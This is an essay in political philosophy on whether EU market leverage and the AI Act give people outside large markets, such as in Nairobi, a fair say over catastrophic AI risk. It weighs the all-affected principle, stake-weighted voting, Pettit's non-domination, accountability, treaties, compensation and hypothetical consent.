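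The obvious version of the principle gives a say to everyone a decision actually affects. Goodin finds this incoherent, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. His article isn't about AI, but a vote on whether to release a dangerous model shows the problem. The model could harm people in Nairobi only if the voters chose to release it. Leaving aside any benefits they might miss, people in Nairobi would therefore be entitled to vote only if the result was release.

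He therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. He writes that this, taken seriously, would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts that this can't be done.

A later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin, 2024), makes the more practical proposal that people abroad might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federal systems divide subjects between levels of government. Goodin argues that geography once made a good boundary for electorates because people dealt with their neighbours more often, more deeply, on more matters and with more certainty than with anyone else. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be neither frequent nor certain, but Goodin allows that a single unlikely dealing, such as one with an oncologist, can matter more than many ordinary ones.

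Critics think the all-affected principle includes too many people. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that the political scientist Robert Dahl called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but worried about where it led. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Grant and Keohane add that anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They also argue there is no global public to hold such votes, because no legal institution defines one and few people follow world affairs closely.

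Fung and Gray are more sympathetic. They use the plot of a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, which benefits some countries but brings worse storms to others. The governments that lose out have no democratic way to object, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. Refusing market access is a much milder response to the same lack of say, though it would do little to stop a billionaire who sells nothing abroad.

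*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises another objection, that the case for global democracy doesn't properly specify what is wrong with being affected by a decision one had no part in. A translator in Lisbon who loses work to a better model and a patient who dies because an attacker used a model to disable her hospital are both affected, but only the patient has clearly been wronged. A narrower principle might give a say only to people whom a decision exposes to serious harm. That would exclude the translator and most of OPEC's customers, but for a risk of global catastrophe it would still include nearly everyone.

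### Weighting a say by what is at stake

Equal votes may be unfair even among people who deserve a say. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. They measure stakes by how the decision affects someone's chances of living well, not by money. They argue that equal votes can be disrespectful when people with little to lose can outvote people with much to lose.

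They also prove a result about voting in which each person has a score that rises with how well their life is going, but more slowly the better off they are. Each person's vote is weighted by the difference between their scores under the two options. If everyone votes in their own interest, the option with the higher total score always wins.

A hypothetical vote, with square roots as the scores, shows how this works. The choice is between releasing an AI model immediately and adding a safeguard first.

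| | Well-being if released at once | Well-being with the safeguard | Scores | Weight of vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 121 | 100 | 11 and 10 | 1 |
| Second customer | 121 | 100 | 11 and 10 | 1 |
| Patient in Nairobi | 1 | 16 | 1 and 4 | 3 |

Immediate release wins two to one if the votes are equal, but the safeguard wins three to two if they are weighted. The weighted result matches the total scores, which are 24 for the safeguard and 23 for immediate release.

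In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) also want votes weighted by stakes, but they object to building one theory of justice into the weights before anyone has voted on that theory. They would count only how much each decision affects a person's interests, because they think people should be co-authors of the collective decisions that shape their lives. They reject a rival scheme from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, in which everyone gets the same total voting power to spread across the decisions that affect them. Under that scheme, a person with many serious interests at stake would have less say over each than a person with few.

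Angell and Huseby argue that proportional votes needn't favour the rich, even though the rich have more property to lose, because the strength of an interest doesn't depend on the sum of money involved. A few poor people who stand to lose a site important to their traditional way of life may have stronger interests than a billionaire with a large investment.

None of these writers discusses market access, but it's hard to see how any of their schemes could justify distributing influence by it. Market leverage depends on spending, and average income in the EU is roughly twenty times Kenya's. If a life counts the same wherever it is lost, people's stakes in avoiding a global catastrophe are about equal, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes when stakes are equal. For smaller harms, Kenyans may have more at stake than Europeans. For example, a rural Kenyan hospital that loses its computers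 often can't send patients to another one nearby, as a Lisbon hospital can.

How much the inequality matters depends on whether people in rich and poor countries want the same thing. If a European rule makes a model harder to use for building a bioweapon, almost everyone in Nairobi would want it too. But suppose a European rule delays by a year a cheap model that can diagnose malaria. Europeans have plenty of doctors and lose little by waiting. People in a Kenyan village with no doctor might prefer to accept the extra risk of getting the model sooner, but EU regulators don't have to consult them.

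### Accountability in place of consent

Market leverage is easier to defend as a way to contest decisions and hold powerful companies to account where no common institution exists than as a form of consent.

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, provides one basis for this in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means you are free in making a choice if nobody has the power to interfere in it without your permission or control. Even if others leave you alone, you aren't free if they could interfere at will were they to turn hostile. He extends this to whole peoples, who he holds should not be dominated by other states or multinational corporations. As *The Domination of States* (2016) explains, his starting point is that dominating a state also means dominating its individual citizens.

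Pettit offers a "tough-luck test" for whether a state dominates its own citizens. If the government builds a prison near someone's home, she should be able to regard it as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile or indifferent will. She can do that if the government acts on terms that she and other citizens jointly impose.

Pettit doesn't discuss AI, but his ideas fit the American order of June 2026 well. The US government could take Anthropic's models away from a hospital in Lisbon without asking anyone there. His ideas fit accidents less well, because he defines domination as a power to interfere intentionally, and no developer intends its model to escape. His test still shows what is wrong, though. If a model from California disabled the Lisbon hospital, patients there could hardly call it tough luck when the people who had accepted the risk didn't answer to them.

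On Pettit's account, domination is worst when someone can interfere without opposition and with nothing to lose. European leverage gives a developer something to lose, so it reduces the developer's power over Europeans without ending it. It does less for Kenyans. Pettit describes a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects well but is under no pressure to continue. The EU doesn't govern Kenya, but Kenyans who rely on its AI rules have a similar problem, since they can't make the EU keep those rules.

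Grant and Keohane define accountability more strictly. It requires standards that the powerful are obliged to meet, information about whether they have met them, and sanctions if they haven't. People must also generally recognise the standards and the authority of those who apply them. Bargaining pressure doesn't meet this definition. When states negotiated tariffs in the nineteenth century, each limited what the others could achieve, but none was accountable to another because none had accepted any prior obligation.

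By that definition, a government is only bargaining when it threatens to shut out a company until it gets what it wants, or raises steel tariffs to change another country's digital rules. Enforcement of the AI Act comes much closer to accountability, because the duties are public in advance, the AI Office can demand evidence, and the Commission has to identify a breach before it can impose a fine. Most of the large American developers have also signed the Code, which is some evidence that they recognise the standards. Their shareholders are a poor substitute for a regulator because, according to Grant and Keohane, shareholders have little reason to object when a company profits at outsiders' expense.

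Accountability has a serious weakness when the harm could be enormous. Grant and Keohane explain that it always works after the fact, although fear of a penalty can deter people beforehand. They contrast it with checks and balances, which stop an action from going ahead unless somebody else agrees. A fine is useful after an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI can still pay it and change its methods. After a global catastrophe, there may be nobody left to pay a fine or collect it. The AI Act requires testing before release but not the Commission's approval, so it provides little of the check needed for the worst risks.

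Grant and Keohane also stress that people need power to hold anyone to account, and that small, poor countries and their publics mostly lack it. Democracy at home doesn't solve this, because a democratic government favours its own citizens over foreigners, and the EU does the same.

### Can a partial say make things worse?

A developer could use the partial say that extraterritorial regulation gives people abroad to deflect their objections. It might tell people in Lisbon that their own regulator had examined its model, as if the examination were permission. The American government could likewise tell foreigners that they have had their chance to object.

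The claim would be false. Meeting the Act's duties shows that a developer has done certain tests and taken certain precautions, but not that anyone exposed to the remaining risk has agreed to bear it. Regulators can help by never describing a model as "approved" when the law doesn't provide for approval.

But a false claim can still do damage if it leads developers to take more risks. In the earlier example, a safeguard halved the risk from one model, from 1% to 0.5%. If a regulator's apparent approval encouraged developers to release three such models instead of one, the total risk would be about 1.5%, higher than the 1% from a single model without the safeguard. The public would still be safer if developers released fewer than two models for every one they would otherwise have released. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and competition between developers probably affects the number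 of releases much more than a regulator's reputation does.

A partial say can also weaken the demand for a better one. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin recalls that radicals in Britain expected the middle classes to help workers get the vote once they had it themselves. Instead, many of the new voters wanted to keep things as they were. Europeans with some influence over AI developers might similarly see less need for a treaty that shares that influence with Kenyans.

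Goodin (2010), in *Global Democracy*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Within countries, universal suffrage came very late in the development of democracy, yet people who dismiss global democracy as unrealistic usually picture it as one vote for every affected person. If international institutions develop in the same way, a narrow form of accountability could be an early step. Both lessons are plausible, and which one applies to AI depends largely on whether the EU lets others use what it learns. It could, for example, share its evaluations with governments that have no evaluators and hear complaints from people outside Europe.

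### Treaty, compensation and hypothetical consent

Leverage looks better or worse depending on the alternative.

| | Can people refuse the risk? | Who decides for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Only if it gives their government a veto | Governments, including unelected ones |
| Compensation | No, but they can claim money for harm | Courts or an international fund |
| Hypothetical consent | No | Whoever predicts what they would have said |
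| Market leverage | They can refuse the product | Regulators of large markets |
| No say | No | The developer and its home state |

A treaty would come closest to consent if it bound the United States and China and gave other countries a real vote on the level of risk. It could also cover models that nobody sells. Grant and Keohane give an example of an institution helping its poor members. Rich countries' farm subsidies were worth seven times their development aid and hurt farmers in very poor countries, and the governments of those poor countries refused to make trade agreements at the WTO without concessions. The rich countries had trouble defending the subsidies because they had spent years criticising other countries' subsidies, and the WTO had begun, haltingly, to restrict them. But the poor countries also had influence because they could withhold their agreement to a trade deal. A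 treaty on AI would give Kenya the same kind of influence only if the developers' home states needed its agreement, and at present they don't.

The notes on Goodin's article describe compensation as a fallback. If the world can't give every affected person a vote, international law could at least make those who cause harm pay for it. This would work tolerably well for a hospital attack that cost 20 million euros, but not for a catastrophe that cost 10 trillion, because even a developer worth 1 trillion could pay only a tenth of the damage, and no payment helps the dead. Paying for harm afterwards also doesn't mean the company had anyone's permission to cause it. Grant and Keohane also note that the world has no liability system through which such claims could reliably succeed.

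Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, because she can't answer and would almost certainly want to live. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all, not even a weak one. A simpler objection in the case of AI is that people in Nairobi, unlike the patient, can answer for themselves. They would also disagree with one another. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for the sake of faster medical research, while a healthy parent of three might not. Asking what people would accept is still useful for regulators who can't consult everyone, as long as they don't treat their own guess as an answer.

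For most people outside the large markets, the realistic alternative for now is no say at all. In the worked example, they then face a 1% risk, compared with 0.5% if European pressure succeeds. The woman in Nairobi is better off if it succeeds, although nobody consults her in either case. She would be worse off only if the European rule deprived her of something she values more than the added safety, such as a year's use of the malaria model. A regulator could often find out whether it would by asking.
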